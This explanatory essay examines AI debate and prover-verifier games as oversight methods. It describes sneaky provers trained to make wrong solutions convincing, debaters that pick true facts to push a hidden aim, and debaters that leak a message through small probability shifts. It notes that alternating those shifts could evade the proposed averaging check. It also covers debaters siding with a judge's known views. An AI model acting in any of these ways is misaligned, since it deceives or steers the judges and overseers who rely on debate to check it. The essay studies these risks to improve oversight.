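When a judge assesses one answer by itself, a vague answer is at least as safe as a precise one because it contains less to refute. This is still true when a critic attacks the answer without offering an alternative. Adding a rival answer can make vagueness riskier, because the judge may prefer the rival for being more specific.

Suppose the judge prefers the transformer plan to "look after the equipment better" unless the opponent exposes an error in the plan, which happens with probability *f*. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the plan's expected reward against the vague answer is

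(1 − *f*) − *f* = 1 − 2*f*

An AI therefore does better by giving the plan if *f* is below one half. If the judge treats any error as fatal, a good opponent will almost always win by pointing out that the figure is 55%, not 60%, so both AIs will give vague advice. If the judge overlooks errors that would not change the town's decision, the plan will usually win.

An AI can also protect a precise answer by saying how sure it is. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. For example, saying that the plan will prevent "50–60%" of power cuts is harder to refute than saying "60%" and much more useful than saying "some".

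Competition between two AIs does not discourage vague answers if neither AI knows anything more specific. It can even encourage false precision if a figure like 57.3% impresses the judge and the judge cannot tell whether anyone measured it.

The scoring rules can also favour safe answers. In a game from *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a player gains 1 point for apparently refuting the previous argument and loses 2 if the other player apparently refutes theirs. In the paper's example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. One AI suggests buying a kitten, and the other objects that a kitten would limit the person's choice of apartments and suggests taking donuts to work instead. The first player gains nothing if the opening suggestion survives, so "spend it sensibly" may be the safest one, unless the judge counts a clearly better suggestion as a refutation.

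Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward the vaguest answer, that nobody can know, only if the debater can justify it. For example, Alice might say that a game of Go will last too long to settle in a debate of 100 moves. She can then play 100 moves against Bob, trying to delay the result while he tries to win quickly. If he wins within those moves, her claim was wrong. People would notice if AIs claimed ignorance on every question, but they might not notice if an AI answered confidently when it should have admitted ignorance.

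### Answers that are easier to defend than to improve on

The switch plan would help the town most, but suppose a judge would understand the case for it only 40% of the time and otherwise choose the transformer plan. The switch plan then loses 60% of debates between the two, so both AIs propose replacing the transformers. The town prevents 55% of its power cuts instead of 90%, and it may never learn that a better plan existed.

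Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate could make AI systems less capable in this way, but reply that people may not want answers that nobody can explain to them, since such answers may be less trustworthy. If a debate-trained system can find and explain the better answer later, debate only delays it. This argument is good when a mistake would be permanent, but weaker when people can test an answer without understanding it, as the town could by trying the new settings for a month.

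### What it costs to make answers easy to check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trade-off, measured at OpenAI. The paper defines a legible solution as one that is clear and easy to check. When a model was trained only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems, it became much more accurate but began solving each problem in several ways, and its writing eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

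They then trained models to play a prover-verifier game. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In both roles it earns a reward for convincing the verifier, but the solution must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The researchers trained the two models in turn for several rounds, so the verifier learned from the sneaky solutions from earlier rounds.

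By the end of training, the helpful solutions were considerably more accurate than at the start and just as legible to people. But they were less accurate than solutions from the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the helpful solutions and 80% for those from the correctness-only model.

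In the game, unlike in debate, the verifier sees one solution at a time, nobody replies to it, and training uses the known correct answers. The 20-point gap is therefore not an estimate of how much debate lowers accuracy. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model through debate, its peak accuracy was only 2.6 points below that of a model trained with known answers, though they did not test whether people found its solutions easier to check.

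Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by using two models. They trained the solver only to get the right answer. The translator then rewrote the solution so that a small verifier could check it, keeping the same final answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A model trained on their version of the ordinary game was right 22.3% of the time.

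That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Kim and Lee note that the model in the ordinary game could not reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its accuracy. They also did not test whether people could check the translated solutions. The translator keeps the solver's answer, so it must present a wrong answer whenever the solver is wrong. Kim and Lee penalized it for making those solutions convincing, but this required knowing which answers were wrong.

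A debate can divide the work in the same way. In the town's case, one AI could choose the switch plan, and another that is good at explaining simulations could argue for it. This would help only if there is an explanation the judge can follow.

More capable models do not necessarily write reasoning that weaker models can use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 models. They showed weaker models progressively longer opening portions of each piece and measured how often those models then reached the right answer. The models whose reasoning helped most tended to be somewhat less accurate themselves (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but second to last at helping weaker models. One exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate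 and also helped the most.

Shorter reasoning was not reliably more useful. GPT-OSS-120B wrote fairly concisely, while Kimi-K2-Thinking was long-winded and repetitive. A strict word limit in a debate might therefore remove steps that a weaker judge needs. But the models wrote this reasoning to solve problems, not to explain the solutions, so a debater trying to persuade a weaker judge might do better.

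### Pursuing another aim with true arguments

Even when the winning answer is correct, the debater may have chosen its arguments for another purpose. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debater arguing, correctly, that a bridge is unsafe. It could prove this with several sets of facts, and it chooses one that suggests someone neglected the bridge's maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a view about who is to blame, which was not part of the question.

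Holland and colleagues measure how much a debate reveals about such a side issue in bits. If neglect and bad design were equally likely explanations at first, learning which is true is worth 1 bit. The formula is

information revealed = uncertainty before the debate − average uncertainty after it

Suppose the debater must show one dangerous fault to prove that the bridge is unsafe, and any dangerous fault is enough. Three quarters of the faults are in rusted parts if the cause is neglect, and one quarter are if the cause is bad design. A debater that picks a fault at random reveals about 0.19 bits about the cause, because a fault in a rusted part raises the probability of neglect from 50% to 75%. A debater that always picks a fault in a rusted part when the cause is neglect, and in an unrusted part otherwise, reveals the full bit to a judge who knows its method.

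The measure misses some kinds of influence. A debater that always showed rusted parts, whatever the cause, would reveal nothing about the cause but could still convince an unsuspecting judge that someone was negligent. Holland and colleagues mention an alternative that measures how close the judge's belief comes to the one the debater wants.

Their main result concerns the debates with a noisy oracle in which Alice states a probability at each step and Bob can dispute it. Alice adds a small amount, Δ, to each probability if the hidden claim is true and subtracts it if the claim is false. The information she reveals grows at least in proportion to

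Δ² × number of rounds

until there is nothing left to reveal. Doubling the number of rounds doubles the information, and doubling Δ quadruples it. If Δ is small enough, Alice wins about as often as she would without the shifts.

Shifts this small would take very many rounds to reveal much. For the most stable calculations, the theorem covers values of Δ below 1/2,400, and even at 1/2,400 the product reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. A debater can reveal far more in a single sentence by choosing which faults to mention, so the bridge example is the more realistic concern for short debates.

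Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge the average error over a recent series of rounds. Averaging cancels most of the random error but leaves any persistent shift. Over *W* rounds, the judge can detect a shift √*W* times smaller than in one round, and 256 rounds are enough to detect a shift of 1/2,400. Under the new rule, a debater with a persistent shift of at least that size wins less than 1% of the time, while an honest debater defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time.

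The check gives the judge more work, and it detects only shifts in one direction. Alice could alternate between raising and lowering her probabilities in a pattern that cancels out on average but still carries the message. The check also doesn't apply to a choice between true facts about a bridge, because there are no errors to average.

For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge penalize a debater if the opponent shows that the debater misled the judge, even if the debate then doesn't answer the original question. Bob has no reason to point out that Alice mentioned only the rusted parts if the judge cares only whether the bridge is safe, but this penalty would give him one.

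### Questions of taste and value

Kovařík and Carey list several questions that two AIs could debate, including the solution to a set of equations, the best restaurant for dinner tonight and which of two immigration policies would do more good. The solution to the equations is easy to check. For the restaurant, two judges with different tastes can choose different winners without either making a mistake. This dependence on taste is an advantage if the judge is the person going to dinner, because the debaters have to find the restaurant that this person would like.

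The difficulty arises when one answer has to serve many people. Suppose 60% of the town's residents care most about cost and the rest care most about reliability. If the majority decides, both AIs will propose the cheapest plan. With three or more options, the votes can also form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose three residents rank the options as follows:

- Ana prefers transformers to switches, and switches to batteries.
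- Ben prefers switches to batteries, and batteries to transformers.
- Cleo prefers batteries to transformers, and transformers to switches.

Transformers beat switches by two votes to one, switches beat batteries, and batteries beat transformers. Each resident's preferences are consistent, but the winner depends on which two plans the AIs debate.

A test of debate on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion cannot count correct answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used 145 such questions, including whether advanced AI threatens humanity. They first recorded which side each of four models took. They then described a judge who would probably disagree with the model and let the model choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely changed sides without a description of the judge.

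We would expect an AI that picks its answers to win debates to favor answers that the person judging already agrees with. On a matter of taste, such an answer may be just what the person wants. On a moral question, a person who hopes to discover that they are wrong may instead hear a good defense of the opinion they already hold.

The judge in the debates was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective. It chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. The researchers think its existing opinions played a large part in this. The debaters won more often when they defended their own views. The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the debaters may have won more often because the judge shared many of their views. When a different model compared individual arguments, it rated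 those that went against the debater's own views as clearer and more relevant.

Studies of controversial claims do not settle how debate would work on moral questions, because the claims they tested are either true or false. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used claims about COVID-19, and the human experiments that Carro and colleagues published in 2026 used claims about technology. Those experiments show that debate can correct people's factual beliefs, but not that it improves their values or what improvement would mean. Without an answer key, it is also harder to tell whether a judge responded to a good reason or to the jargon and long speeches that Liu and colleagues tested.

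Irving and colleagues recognised that someone might expect debate to work for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it would work for complex moral questions. They proposed testing whether longer debates reduce bias on a subject where people's unaided answers tend to be biased. Researchers can do this without an answer key. For example, they could describe the same dilemma in two ways that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as a person's name, and check whether judges give both versions the same verdict more often after a debate.
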